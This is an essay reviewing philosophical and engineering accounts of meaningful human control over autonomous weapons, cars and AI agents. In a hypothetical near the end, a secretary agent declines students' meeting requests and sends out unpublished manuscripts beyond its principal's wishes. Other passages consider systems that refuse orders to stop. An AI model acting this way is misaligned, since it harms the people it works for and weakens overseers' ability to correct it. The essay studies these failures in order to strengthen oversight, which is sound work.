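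Another of Wood's examples sets too low a standard for meaningful control. Wood says that someone who fires a gun blindly into the air has meaningful control over the gun, though not over where the bullets land, and is using that control with gross negligence. By this standard, the person at Article 36's fire button also seems to have meaningful control, because they operate the button properly. Excluding that person requires a stricter test, which Wood gives later in the paper.

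### Extending the will and offloading it

Wood calls a machine "will-extending" when it carries out what its user intends and the user is competent with it. A competent user can reasonably foresee what the machine will bring about and knows how to narrow the possibilities further. A "will-offloading" system leads people to defer to it instead of deciding for themselves. The person at the fire button and the blind shooter both fail the test of competence, regardless of what Wood says about the gun.

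Wood's main example of will-offloading is software that sifts intelligence and recommends targets but can't fire. Because the recommendation comes first, it influences how an officer thinks about everything that follows. An officer who trusts the software more than their own judgement may approve whatever it suggests. Wood concludes that such an officer isn't meaningfully in control, even though a human makes the final choice about every strike. The user of an off-the-loop weapon, by contrast, must think about targets, bystanders and limits beforehand, and can change the plan until launch.

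Welsh distinguishes the policy loop, where people set the rules, from the firing loop. The officer who approves recommendations is in the firing loop but may have had no part in deciding what the software looks for. The user of the anti-tank weapon is only in the policy loop. Wood holds that the policy loop is what matters, and that some off-the-loop weapons are therefore under more human control than some weapons that fire only on a person's command.

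However, people can also leave it to software to set the limits. Suppose planning software proposes the area, the hour and the target profile, and a tired commander accepts all three. The commander has set the limits only in the sense that the person who presses the button has fired the weapon. Wood grants that design and training affect whether people defer to decision-support software in this way, and that they could defer to other systems too. Inspecting a weapon is therefore not enough to tell whether it extends its user's will.

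The distinction also affects who takes the blame. Human Rights Watch argues that a commander without meaningful control would escape liability, because the weapon acted independently and the commander could neither prevent nor punish what it did. For Wood, the users of a will-extending weapon remain responsible for everything it brings about, including the strike on the bulldozer. The principle is morally attractive, but a court would still have to find that the commander had broken a law. Roff and Moyes note that international law has no framework for prosecuting recklessness during hostilities, probably the charge that would best fit the use of a badly limited weapon.

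### Control spread among many people

Horowitz and Scharre reached a position close to Wood's ten years earlier by looking at how armed forces use existing weapons. They were writing for the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, and they gave three conditions for meaningful human control:

- Operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons.
- They know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they do is lawful.
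- Proper design, testing and training give them effective control over the weapon's use.

None of these conditions requires that anyone be able to recall a weapon. In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a campaigning group of experts, asked for commanders to have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area and a means of rapidly stopping an attack. Horowitz and Scharre wrote partly in response, arguing that people have fought without perfect awareness since at least the invention of the catapult, and that nobody can call back a thrown rock. Almost no weapon has ever met the committee's standard, so it can't show what is new about autonomy.

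The reply is fair, but the rock is a limited precedent because the thrower chose the target and the rock lands within seconds. It shows that people can control an act they can't take back, but not that they can control a machine that selects its own targets for a week. Horowitz and Scharre themselves point out a new danger, that a faulty autonomous weapon could attack many wrong targets. They also leave open whether the control that matters belongs to the commander who writes the rules of engagement, the one who orders a particular attack, or the people who design the weapon.

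Perhaps control belongs to all of them. Wood cites the scholar Merel Ekelhof's point that military procedures already spread control over weapons through a complex process. Horowitz and Scharre describe how this works when an aircraft bombs a fixed target. Lawyers, staff and commanders select and authorise the target in advance. The pilot carries out the mission, relying on sensors and computers to find the target and guide the bomb. Like the person at the fire button, the pilot may know little about why the building is a target, but other people have considered that question for this particular building, and each is responsible for their own part.

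This account makes it hard to insist that one person control everything. Moyes accepts that the necessary information may come from many people and machines, but says it must come together at some point so that someone can make an informed judgement. Otherwise, a lawyer might approve a building as a target on Monday and a pilot might bomb it on Thursday, without either learning that a family moved in on Wednesday.

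### Directives written in advance

Devitt proposes recording the commander's decisions in a formal document, the advance control directive. It is meant for systems that people can't usefully follow while they run. Some, such as software that counters cyberattacks, are too fast. Others, such as a craft on a long undersea patrol, are so slow that their supervisors stop paying attention. Swarms have too many members to follow. Before signing the directive, the commander would rehearse with a simulation, slowed down for the cyber defences and sped up for the patrol. The commander would also have to know how the system reasons and under what conditions it halts.

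A directive also has to cover what the system won't do. Devitt imagines an autonomous vessel that comes near a stranded ship with Australian citizens aboard. The vessel could help them only by revealing its position. A commander who never considered such a case would still be responsible for the vessel's failure to act.

Devitt models this approach on the directives that patients have written about their future care since the 1970s. Devitt acknowledges a lot of evidence that these documents fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because a patient's condition changes quickly and no conversation beforehand covers everything that might happen. But Devitt argues that people can restrict a machine in ways they can't restrict a patient, and that a machine won't change its mind, so planning may succeed for a limited set of functions.

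The comparison has two other weaknesses. First, relatives and doctors use their judgement to apply a care directive to what has happened, whereas no one exercises such judgement when an off-the-loop weapon acts. Second, patients sign for risks to their own bodies, but most of the people a weapon might harm have not agreed to the risk. Devitt notes a related difference, that the commander who signs faces little physical danger, and replies that the commander does risk legal blame and psychological harm.

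According to Devitt, a detailed phased plan nearly led the British forces to disaster at the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War. Devitt concludes that both commanders and autonomous systems must be able to adapt. But a system that adapts is harder to limit in advance, and the same difficulty arises for AI agents with written instructions.

### What Wood has to assume

Wood assumes that everyone involved is acting in good faith and trying to obey the law. If they are not, Wood says, no rule will matter, so there is no point in discussing human control. But this overlooks the many people who act in good faith under pressure and tend to read vague limits generously. Moyes's main worry is that, as weapons become able to operate more widely, armed forces may gradually count larger and larger operations as a single attack, even if nobody is dishonest. Definite treaty limits on time and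 area would leave less room for this.

Wood's defence of off-the-loop weapons also excludes those that learn while in use. A weapon that changed its own criteria for identifying a tank would no longer be following the rules its user set, and Wood says such weapons probably ought not to be deployed at all.

The user must also know the weapon's weaknesses. This is easy in the anti-tank example because Wood specifies that the weapon confuses tanks with bulldozers, but a user can't plan around a confusion that nobody has discovered. Testing helps, and Horowitz and Scharre report that the US defence department's directive on autonomous weapons calls for tests in realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt. In Wood's example, an enemy who learned of the weapon's limits could adapt by parking tanks on farms.

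Finally, the surroundings must stay roughly as the user expected. The night-time limit works because farmers are usually asleep, but a farmer who expects rain in the morning may harvest until midnight. Circumstances can change even while a bullet is in the air, as Wood points out, but much more can change in a week. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 1 per cent chance in any hour that a civilian bulldozer enters the area, and that the hours are independent. The chance that at least one enters within *h* hours is then 1 − 0.99<sup>*h*</sup>, which is about 21 per cent for a day and about 82 per cent for a week. If the weapon covers four such areas, the chance for a day rises to about 62 per cent.

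The actual numbers would depend on the place. Moyes notes that a commander may understand a large stretch of sea better than a small piece of land.

### A month over a province

Wood agrees that users will need more extensive precautions as the distance between launch and strike grows, and that responsible use requires narrow limits on time and place. So Wood and Article 36 may object to many of the same missions. They differ in principle, because Wood denies that distance of any kind inherently undermines meaningful control.

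In Wood's example, a combatant wants to destroy every armoured vehicle in grid square D-14 and sends a weapon that can do so, and every strike on such a vehicle carries out that wish. If the weapon instead patrolled a whole province for a month, each strike would still fit the wish as originally expressed, but the combatant could no longer foresee the circumstances of most strikes. By Wood's own test of competence, the weapon would then probably no longer extend anyone's will.

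The commander's will can also change after launch. If the two sides agree a ceasefire on the ninth day, the commander no longer wants any tanks destroyed, but a weapon that nobody can reach will go on destroying them. It then extends the will the commander had at launch, against their current one. Wood's thermostat, whose owner could change it only in the morning, has the same defect, with harmless results. Wood attributes the cold room to the owner's forgetfulness, but even a commander with a perfect memory could not have known on the first day that there would be a ceasefire on the ninth.

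An expiry time or a smaller area would reduce this problem, and Wood can accept both because they are limits set in advance. But within those limits, the commander can act on a change of mind only if there is a way to call the weapon off.

Defenders of contemporaneous control can also point to surrender. Human Rights Watch lists recognising wounded or surrendering soldiers among the tasks that require human qualities. The anti-tank weapon detects shape, sound and vibration, none of which change when a crew wants to surrender but its engine is still running. A short mission makes this situation rarer, but when it happens, the crew's best hope is a person who can see them and stop the strike. A shell in flight can't respond to a surrender either, but it leaves only seconds in which the crew might surrender.

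The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) takes a position between the two sides. Devitt reports that since 2021 it has called for a ban on autonomous weapons that select people as targets, and for effective supervision of other autonomous weapons, with the ability to intervene and switch them off. In *Autonomous weapons* (November 2026), the ICRC still urged states to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force. But supervision would protect the surrendering crew only if the supervisor noticed them and could stop the weapon in time.

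## Control as a system's responsiveness to human reasons

Wood and Article 36 disagree about when people have to exercise control. In an influential philosophical account, *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) focus instead on what a system's behaviour depends on. They argue that a system is under meaningful human control only if it responds to the relevant human reasons, so that different reasons would have led to different behaviour. On their account, someone must also understand the system and recognise that they are responsible for what it does, but no one has to operate it while it runs.

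### A theory borrowed from free will

Some philosophers think people are responsible for their actions only if they have a special power to act independently of causes such as genes and upbringing. Compatibilists think people can be responsible even for actions that have such causes. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven prefer compatibilism for their purpose, because if responsibility depended on a power that only humans have, handing a decision to a machine might leave nobody responsible for it.

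They start from a compatibilist theory that John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza published in 1998. It holds that people are responsible for an action only if they have "guidance control" over it, which has two parts. First, the process that led to the action must respond to reasons. In a wide enough range of circumstances, it would lead the person to recognise a strong reason to act differently and to act on it. An agoraphobic who sees someone in trouble on the street may agree that they ought to help and still be unable to go outside, so the process that keeps them inside doesn't respond to reasons well enough.

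Second, the process must be the person's own. Brainwashed people may respond to reasons, but someone else implanted the process by which they do so. People who toss a coin to settle an important matter chose that method themselves, so they are responsible for the outcome.

Fischer and Ravizza were describing processes inside one person's head. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that many philosophers now think the mind extends into tools and surroundings. An autonomous machine could then be part of the process by which a person acts, and the whole process, including the machine, should meet similar conditions, which they call tracking and tracing.

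### Tracking

The word "tracking" comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose a tennis fan is watching Federer play Nadal in a Wimbledon final and goes to make coffee. Rain stops the match, and the broadcaster shows the previous year's final, when Federer also beat Nadal. The fan comes back, sees Federer serving for the match, switches off the television and concludes that Federer is the new champion. The live match later resumes, and Federer wins. The fan's belief was true and reasonable, but Nozick would not call it knowledge, because the fan would have believed it even if Federer had lost.

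Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply this counterfactual test to facts and to reasons. An officer might use a system to find out whether there are children at a target. The system tracks the facts if it would report children when they were there and not otherwise. It tracks the officer's reasons if its behaviour would change when those reasons changed. If the supposed children turn out to be young men carrying explosives, the officer may gain a reason to attack, and the system should respond to that too.

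A good record doesn't prove that a system passes. In one of their examples, an image classifier is trained to tell wolves from huskies and gets every new picture right. But most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow and the huskies did not, and the classifier is detecting the snow. It would label a husky in snow a wolf. To track wolves, it would have to give the right answer against many different backgrounds, including ones it rarely encounters.

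Tracking can also depend on what the user knows. A fuel gauge that always shows 10 per cent too much is good enough for a crew who know about the error, but not for a new crew who don't. No real system responds correctly every time. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that someone has to set a threshold for how much responsiveness is enough in each use, which their test does not provide.

### Tracing

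A drunk driver who causes a crash may be unable to make responsible decisions at that moment. We still blame the driver, because they chose to drink earlier, knowing that they would drive. Philosophers call this tracing responsibility back to an earlier act. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the idea from one person's past to everyone who designs, programs, deploys or operates a system.

Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and that others may justifiably hold them to account for its effects. The same person must meet both requirements. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but think only the commanders are accountable for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. Each group meets only one requirement, which creates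 a responsibility gap, a harm for which no person can fairly be held responsible.

Naming someone in a contract or an order doesn't close a responsibility gap. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, describes an imaginary recruiter called Herbert, who rejects an applicant on the advice of an accredited program. The program gives no reasons for its advice, and Herbert doesn't know that it is biased against Black women. He has the final say, but he can't explain the rejection or see that it is discriminatory. Explanations from the program might help, though Kozlovski quotes Santoni de Sio's warning that they are neither necessary nor sufficient to close responsibility gaps.

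Tracing also requires people to act before anything goes wrong. Airline pilots, for example, should check that the cockpit systems will let them do what they ought to do, such as override an automatic collision-avoidance manoeuvre when justified. They can't inspect everything themselves, so designers have a duty to make such checks possible. If a pilot relied in good faith on a part that a mechanic had neglected, responsibility may pass to the mechanic.

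### Control from a distance

A system can track the reasons of designers, legislators or officials rather than those of its users. A driverless car that stops at a red light while its passenger sleeps is responding to the reasons of the people who made the traffic rules. It can ignore a passenger who thinks it need not stop. The person who satisfies the tracing condition may also have done their work long before the journey.

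People can also improve tracking by changing the surroundings. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a car that can't deal safely with cyclists could stay under meaningful control if it had its own lane. This resembles Wood's method of keeping an anti-tank weapon away from farms. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that control doesn't require someone near the machine when it acts, but they doubt that existing military procedures are enough. A commander would have to understand, among much else, how reliable the weapon is in that place and how open it is to enemy tampering. They conclude that a current robot that started attacks unsupervised in unstructured surroundings would not be under meaningful control, but that a future one might be.

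By this measure, a more capable machine can be under more human control. A car that pulls over for an ambulance makes more choices without the driver than one that only holds its lane, but it responds to more of the driver's and the public's reasons. However, the extra ability may come from software that is harder to understand, in which case the same improvement could strengthen tracking and weaken tracing.

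### The driver's plan to arrive safely

Someone must decide which human reasons matter before a car can track them. Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio proposed a scale that runs from proximal to distal reasons. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) describes the scale using their example of a car that steers right. The driver may intend to leave the motorway, want to get home, plan an early night and hope to do well at work the next day, all of which explain the same turn. The intention to steer right is the most proximal reason because it is simple and close to the act. The plan to get home safely is more distal, and the traffic laws and social norms that constrain everyone's plans are more distal still.

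Mecacci and Santoni de Sio applied the scale to "dual-mode" cars, which a human and an automated system take turns driving. Such a car may brake and merge well, and it responds almost perfectly to the driver's proximal reasons. It slows down when the driver presses the brake and hands back control when the driver touches the wheel in automated mode.

In 2016, a car crashed in automated mode and killed its driver. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven write that its software had mistaken a large white lorry for a piece of sky. The driver could control the car in the narrow sense that it would have stopped if they had braked in time. But the driver wanted both to stop steering and to arrive alive, and the car met only the first of these aims. It did not detect the lorry, and it had not slowed down and stopped at the roadside earlier, when the driver failed to respond to repeated warnings. Mecacci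 and Santoni de Sio argue that the car would have needed more automation to track the driver's plan.

They also sketched a simple rule under which such cars act on the most proximal reason that doesn't conflict with a more distal one. If a driver steers towards another vehicle, the car takes over, because the plan to arrive safely overrides the steering. They acknowledged that this rule favours safety over the driver's freedom and that designers could choose another.

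But a reason's distance from the act is a doubtful guide to its importance. Suppose a driver crosses a solid white line to avoid a child. The swerve breaks a traffic law and protects a life, and both the law and the value of life are distal reasons. The car needs to give the child's life more weight than the law, and the scale alone doesn't establish that priority.

### Reasons that move people and reasons that count

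Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a commander who knows that a weapon can't comply with the law of war and uses it for an unlawful attack. They count the weapon as under meaningful human control because it responds to the commander's reasons, even though those reasons are bad. This sensibly separates being in control from behaving well, but it is in some tension with their definition of tracking, which requires a response to the relevant *moral* reasons.

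Veluwenkamp attributes the problem to an ambiguity in the word "reason". A motivating reason is what moves someone to act, usually a belief and a desire. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of the act. Alida takes an umbrella to work because she thinks it will rain and doesn't want to get wet. If it isn't going to rain, she has a motivating reason but no normative one.

Veluwenkamp argues that tracking must concern normative reasons because the theory it comes from does. Drug addicts respond very well to their motivating reasons, including an overwhelming desire for the drug, but they lack control because they can't respond to the good reasons for stopping. Engineers should therefore build systems that follow the reasons people have, which may differ from the reasons they think they have. On this reading, the commander's unlawful attack would apparently fail the tracking condition,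 since the weapon didn't respond to facts that counted decisively against attacking.

Kozlovski replies that people may also want a system to carry out their bad decisions. It would seem reasonable for a car to refuse to flatten a neighbour's flower bed for revenge. But if a gambling addict tells the car to drive to a casino, intending to gamble away their child's college fund, it is far from clear that the car should refuse, even though the decision is terrible. A car that obeyed only good reasons would be a kind of guardian to its owner, who might fairly complain of having lost control of it.

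Veluwenkamp's other objection concerns whose reasons these are. According to classical utilitarianism, everyone has a moral reason to do whatever produces the most happiness. Such reasons are "agent-neutral", meaning that a reason for one person is equally a reason for anyone else in the same circumstances. The argument then runs:

1. An account of meaningful human control should tell us who is responsible when a system causes harm.
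2. Tracking plays an important part in this, because the people whose reasons the system tracks are supposed to be the ones in control.
3. If all reasons are agent-neutral, no set of reasons belongs to the operator rather than the designer, so tracking can't pick anyone out.
4. The account is therefore incompatible with any theory on which all reasons are agent-neutral.

For example, if a car slows down in the rain because this saves lives, its driver, its designer and a passer-by all share that reason. Knowing that the car tracks this reason doesn't help us decide whom to blame if it slows down too late.

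Veluwenkamp sees three possible responses. Defenders of the account could deny that all reasons are agent-neutral, but they would then have to reject a popular family of moral theories. They could switch to motivating reasons, which always belong to somebody, but they would lose the support of the theory of responsibility they started from. Or they could stop using tracking to assign responsibility and use tracing instead. Veluwenkamp prefers this last option, while others have tried to tie reasons to people's roles.

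Leaving responsibility to tracing answers the objection, but it changes what tracking measures. If the relevant reasons are facts that count for everyone, a system could track them perfectly while ignoring everything anyone told it. Kozlovski describes tracking as a form of the "alignment problem", the problem of getting AI systems to act in accordance with human values. People don't necessarily control a well-aligned system, so on this reading the "human" part of meaningful human control has to come mostly from tracing.

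Kozlovski's own objection is that reasons often fail to settle what to do. Someone choosing between a career in law and one as a clarinettist may find that neither is better. The two aren't exactly equal either, since a slightly higher salary for the lawyer need not settle the choice. A careers program that tracked every reason would still have no basis for recommending one over the other. The philosopher Ruth Chang thinks that people shape who they are by committing to an option in such cases. If so, a program that quietly picked for its user would take away an important chance to do this, yet it could still pass the tracking test. The program could hand the choice back to the user, but a self-driving car at a junction may not have time.

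### Wood's thermostat

Wood objects that people control many devices that don't track moral reasons. For example, Wood counts an office thermostat as controlled even on the day it endangers a visiting colleague's health. Wood adds that international law doesn't require weapons to track reasons, because weapons aren't expected to make decisions. Wood still thinks that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven have given meaningful human control a solid philosophical grounding.

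Part of the objection rests on too demanding a view of tracking. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a machine needs no general capacity for moral understanding. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues compare tracking to mercury rising and falling with the temperature in a thermometer, which also takes no understanding. The "system" that has to track reasons also includes the people around the machine. If the owner of an ordinary thermostat remembers the colleague's illness and turns up the heating, the owner and the thermostat together respond to the moral reason.

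But in Wood's version the owner can change the settings only early in the morning. Suppose the owner remembers the colleague at noon. The owner now recognises a strong reason to warm the room, but the room stays cold. On this account, the arrangement plausibly works on ordinary days and fails on this one. The owner had no control over the temperature that afternoon, whatever control they had in the morning.

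The objection is stronger against the claim that autonomous weapons aren't under meaningful human control because they can't follow the reasoning that the law requires. If the weapon itself had to follow this reasoning, a simple shell would fail too. But if the people who plan its use can do the reasoning for it, the account comes close to Wood's own view that limits set in advance can be enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven seem to accept this when they give the limited car its own lane. Control then depends on whether the limits keep the machine out of situations it can't handle.

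### A system that nobody can stop

Suppose a driverless car has no brake pedal, stop button or radio link, but always drives as its passengers would want and the law requires. It seems to satisfy the tracking condition. Its designers understand it and accept responsibility for it, so it also satisfies the tracing condition. Yet it is odd to say that anyone in the car is in control.

Fischer and Ravizza's theory makes this result less surprising, because control in their sense depends on how the process behind an action would respond to different reasons. The person doesn't have to be able to act differently. John Locke imagined a man who happily stays in a room to talk to a friend, not knowing that the door is locked. The man can't leave, but he may well be responsible for staying, because he stays for his own reasons.

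Locke's man, however, acts directly on his own reasons, while a car has to get its passengers' reasons from instructions, rules and predictions, any of which can be wrong. If the passengers can't stop the car, they can't correct a mistake.

A defender of the account could reply that the car isn't tracking anyone's reasons if it drives on when a passenger has good reason to stop. By the same argument, a weapon that keeps destroying tanks after a ceasefire fails the tracking condition, whatever the commander wanted at launch. So the account is stricter here than Wood's, which allows that people can meaningfully control weapons they can't recall. The reply works in theory, but nobody can test a car in every situation it might meet, and the husky classifier looked perfect until someone thought to check the effect of snow. A stop button is useful because it can work even in situations the designers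 never considered.

If tracking concerns only normative reasons, a system might even track reasons better by refusing a mistaken order to stop. People accept some refusals, such as the lock that prevents pilots from engaging reverse thrust in the air, but engineers worked out that case beforehand and pilots know about it. A machine that judged each order on its merits would leave people with no remedy when it judged wrongly. The power to stop a system is therefore worth requiring separately in most uses, even if a system could meet both conditions without it.

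### What an engineer would check

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues tried to turn tracking and tracing into four properties that engineers can design for. The first builds on the car industry's "operational design domain", the set of roads, weather and other conditions in which an automated car is designed to work. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add a moral boundary to this technical one. A hammer *can* injure someone, for example, but people ought to use it only on nails. Applied to their two examples, the car that needs an alert driver and the software that scores job interviews, the properties suggest questions like these:

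| Property | Automated car | Hiring software |
|---|---|---|
| The system has an explicit domain of morally significant situations and stays within it | On which roads, and among which road users, can the car drive itself, and should it? | For which jobs should software score candidates, and should it use their facial expressions? |
| People and software have compatible representations of the situation and of each other | Does the driver know what the car fails to detect? | Does the employer mean the same by "creative" as the score measures? |
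| People's responsibility matches their ability and authority | Can a driver realistically take over after a warning? | Can the recruiter see why a candidate failed and reverse the result? |
| Explicit links connect the software's actions to people who know they are responsible | Who approved this version of the software for this road? | Who set the pass mark, and do they know that they answer for the rejections? |

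The hiring software may have the same fault as the husky classifier. The employer hopes it will make the staff more diverse, but it learned from recordings of current employees and their annual reviews, so it could be scoring candidates on how closely they resemble those employees. An engineer could test for this by changing a candidate's accent or expression, keeping the answers the same, and checking whether the score changes. Kozlovski points out that a moral boundary only rules out some reasons, and that the remaining ones may not settle a choice.

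Steven Umbrello, a philosopher of technology, thinks military systems need both good design and the planning that Merel Ekelhof describes, in which staff locate a target, estimate the civilian harm and recommend weapons before the pilot takes off. Umbrello calls this planning the operational "level of abstraction", and treats tracking and tracing as matters for the design level. The two levels depend on each other, because a weapon that doesn't respond to the limits planners set can ruin a careful plan, and planners who don't understand a well-designed weapon can misuse it.

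Engineers following Umbrello would bring planners into the design team and check that the weapon responds to the purposes and limits in a real mission plan. The planners would make sure they knew the weapon's capabilities before choosing it. Umbrello concludes that even "full" autonomy need not be a problem if the design and planning levels fit together. That seems too optimistic, because Umbrello also concedes that robots on the ground will often meet changing situations for which operational planning may be insufficient, and people most need some assurance of control in those situations.

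In *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, Calvert (2025) reviews work on defence, automated driving and healthcare, then offers a general framework for safety-critical systems. An engineer using it would begin with a diagram of the machine and its user, surrounded by the remote supervisor, designers, trainers, regulators, wider society and the physical environment. The engineer would then follow the chain of control from each person to the machine, checking whether that person knows enough to act and has the means to do so.

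The diagram also covers how users learn from experience over time, and how designers and regulators can change the software, training or rules after something goes wrong. The engineer checks that reports of failures reach the people who can make these changes. Calvert also asks for redundancy, such as a remote supervisor who can step in when the user and machine are losing control, and notes that the existing theory does not account for it. Such a supervisor would partly address the case of the car that nobody can stop, if the remote link works.

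Calvert admits that the framework captures tracking less well than tracing. For tracing, an engineer can check whether an operator has had the right training. For tracking, someone has to define the relevant reasons for each new system and then show that the system responds to them. Suryana's (2026) doctoral dissertation at Delft, *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, takes up this problem. A basic test is to change one relevant fact at a time, such as whether a cyclist is waiting at the junction, and see whether the car's behaviour changes as it should, though this only covers facts the engineer has thought of.

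## What meaningful control of AI agents would involve

A car meets a limited range of situations, and an engineer can at least list the main ones, but an AI agent may take on almost any task, in steps nobody planned. Baum and colleagues ask how a person could control such a system, using the example of a software secretary. It sorts the messages of a woman who leads a research group, drafts routine replies, schedules her meetings and declines low-priority requests. It handles dozens of items an hour.

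Over one week the agent declines many meetings, each for a decent reason: the slot is taken, the sender is unfamiliar, or the topic looks minor. But students tend to ask for supervision at short notice, after journalists and collaborators have booked the time, so most of the refusals go to students. The group leader considers mentoring a central part of her job and would have objected to this pattern, but no single refusal gave her a reason to.

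The agent also sends an unpublished manuscript to a researcher who asked about it, which seems helpful. After it does this half a dozen times, confidential work is circulating more widely than she would allow.

### Too many steps to approve

The group leader could approve every step. If the agent handles 30 items an hour for 40 hours a week, and she spends a minute on each, she loses 20 hours, in which she could answer much of the mail herself. The agent also has to stop and wait for her. Staff at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, already have this problem. *At Anthropic, AI agents wait on people 80% of the time* (Fortin, 2026) reports the company's findings about its own workforce. The sessions that employees steer themselves are idle about 80 per cent of the time, waiting for a person to answer. Even non-technical staff would need more than half their working week to read everything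 their agents write.

Approving each step might not reveal the pattern anyway, because the group leader would see one reasonable refusal after another.

She could instead review the totals every Friday. Suppose students, journalists and collaborators each send 20 requests, and the agent declines 15 from students and 3 from the other two groups combined. A report that it declined 18 of 60 requests looks unremarkable. She will see the problem only if she already suspects that the sender matters and sorts the refusals that way, and by then 15 students will have gone without a meeting.

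Matching human authority to the risk of each task, as Liu and Xu propose, doesn't help much either, because declining a meeting is among the most routine office tasks. The risk in this example lies in the series of refusals, which nobody has classified as a task.

### The normative agenda

Baum and colleagues propose that the person an agent works for, whom they call the principal, should write a "normative agenda" before the agent starts. This is an explicit statement of the terms on which she delegates the work. It has four kinds of content, which for the secretary might include:

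- purposes, such as keeping the correspondence moving while protecting time for research
- permissions, such as being free to send published papers but never unpublished ones
- considerations, such as the importance of supervising students even when they ask late
- conditions for calling a human, such as a second refusal to the same student.

The principal can decide in advance when the agent should call a human, which restores some control while the agent is running. Baum and colleagues therefore regard this "anticipatory oversight" as a complement to intervention during the run.

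These considerations are the distal reasons that Mecacci and Santoni de Sio say a car should track. They can't all be fixed rules. The group leader may be happy for the agent to decline unsolicited media requests, but not one from an old collaborator who is writing as a journalist. Baum and colleagues argue that no fuller version of the rule could anticipate every such exception, so the agent also needs the reasons behind the rule.

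This requires a lot of the software. Baum and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Kilov and colleagues, in which language models did well on ready-made ethical problems but struggled to pick out the morally relevant details from cluttered descriptions. Newer models may do better, but they would need to notice details like a student's crisis mentioned in the sixth paragraph of a long email.

Writing an agenda doesn't make an agent follow it. Developers can train the agent to respond to the reasons in the agenda. They can also build limits into the agent's software. In a design by Jahn and colleagues, one component works out which types of action are permissible, another chooses among them, and a guard enforces the result. Finally, developers can limit the agent from outside, by confining it to a closed-off part of the computer or using a monitor that can halt it. Baum and colleagues expect people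 to need all three methods.

After the run, the principal inspects what the agent did and revises the agenda. She may discover commitments she had never written down, such as the importance of mentoring, or conflicts she had left open. For example, a student may need urgent help on the day a funder expects a report, and the agent will have favoured one of them. The students can object too, perhaps on grounds she hadn't thought of. Some checks happen within a session and others over weeks or months, and she should reconsider the whole agenda when her job changes.

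For this to work, the software must be able to store reasons as well as rules, and it must apply each revision promptly. It must also keep records that a person can realistically read, because a million machine-readable justifications would be useless to the group leader even if all were correct.

Devitt's advance control directives for military systems also record limits beforehand, but the normative agenda depends much more on revision. An incomplete first draft is therefore less of a problem, but the early mistakes that lead to improvements harm the people they affect. Although the group leader can apologise to the students and rearrange the meetings, she can't take back a manuscript once it has been sent. She could reduce the risk by testing her draft on a simulated inbox, as Baum and colleagues suggest, and by forbidding irreversible acts from the start.

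### How roles settle whose reasons count

Baum and colleagues appeal to roles to answer Veluwenkamp's objection that reasons shared by everyone can't single out who is responsible. The group leader has duties to these particular students as their supervisor, and she has to respect her institution's confidentiality rules as a member of it. Perhaps everyone has some reason to care about students and secrets, but these reasons are on her agenda because of the positions she holds, so the agent is tracking *her* reasons.

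Roles also save work, because they supply much of an agenda before she writes anything. But they can conflict with each other or with her private standards. If she is stricter about confidentiality than her institution, she has to decide which standard the agent should apply, and she may not notice this choice until she sees what the agent has been sending out.

The reply succeeds for people with well-defined jobs, and Baum and colleagues accept that it limits their account to such cases. It is less clear that roles are needed to identify who is responsible. The group leader wrote the agenda and switched the agent on, so a signature would identify her just as well. Roles seem more useful as a standard for judging what she wrote. A supervisor who leaves students out of the agenda has omitted something her position required, whether or not she cares about mentoring.

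### Strict moral answerability

Suppose the group leader writes a good agenda and checks the records carefully, but the agent leaks a confidential draft through a kind of exchange nobody had seen before. She didn't foresee the leak, had no chance to stop it and did nothing wrong. If responsibility requires fault, foresight or control over the particular act, this is a responsibility gap.

Baum and colleagues fill the gap with "strict moral answerability", an idea that Kiener, a co-author, had developed earlier. People are answerable for a harm if others are entitled to demand their reasons. This answerability is strict in the legal sense, meaning that it does not require intention, recklessness or negligence. The group leader therefore owes an explanation of what she told the agent, and why, to the collaborator whose draft leaked.

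She may be able to justify what happened by showing that nothing was wrong with it, or excuse it by admitting that the agenda had a gap but showing that she couldn't reasonably have known. She is open to blame only if she can do neither. She owes the explanation even if she can't reconstruct what the agent was doing, because the collaborator's right to ask doesn't depend on how good the records are.

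The philosopher David Shoemaker thinks people are answerable only if they had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against what they did. Nobody has that opportunity when the harm is unforeseeable. Kiener replies that there are two kinds of opportunity, one at the moment of the harm and one earlier, when precautions can be taken. The group leader had no opportunity at the moment of the leak, but she had earlier chances to take precautions against leaks in general, and the reasons against leaking were her reasons for taking them. She gets another chance to take them each time she revises the agenda.

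This is convincing when the harm is of a known type. If nobody had imagined that type of harm, she had no earlier chance to guard against it either. Baum and colleagues restrict answerability to harms that her role required her to guard against. That helps, but a type of harm can be described broadly or narrowly, and her list of worries included leaks in general but not this particular kind.

Answerability is also not evidence of control. The group leader would owe an explanation whether the agent followed her agenda perfectly or ignored it entirely. An organisation could name an answerable person for each of its agents and still have no control over what any of them did.

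### Four places where the chain can break

An agenda can fail at four points, and Baum and colleagues link each to the party who should answer for it:

| Failure | How it might happen with the secretary agent | Who should answer |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The group leader leaves students out of the agenda. | The group leader |
| Translation | She writes that students matter, but the software can't hold this in a form the agent can use. | The agent's provider |
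| Compliance | The agent has a usable instruction and declines the students anyway. | The agent's provider |
| Inspection | Nobody notices the pattern of refusals. | The group leader if she didn't look, or the provider if the records were unreadable |

One harm can involve several of these failures. Baum and colleagues argue that holding one person more responsible doesn't make the others less responsible. The group leader and the provider can both be fully answerable for the same missed meeting. Baum and colleagues consider this more manageable than a responsibility gap, because people only have to decide whom to ask first. But each party will have an incentive to say that the failure happened in the other's row of the table.

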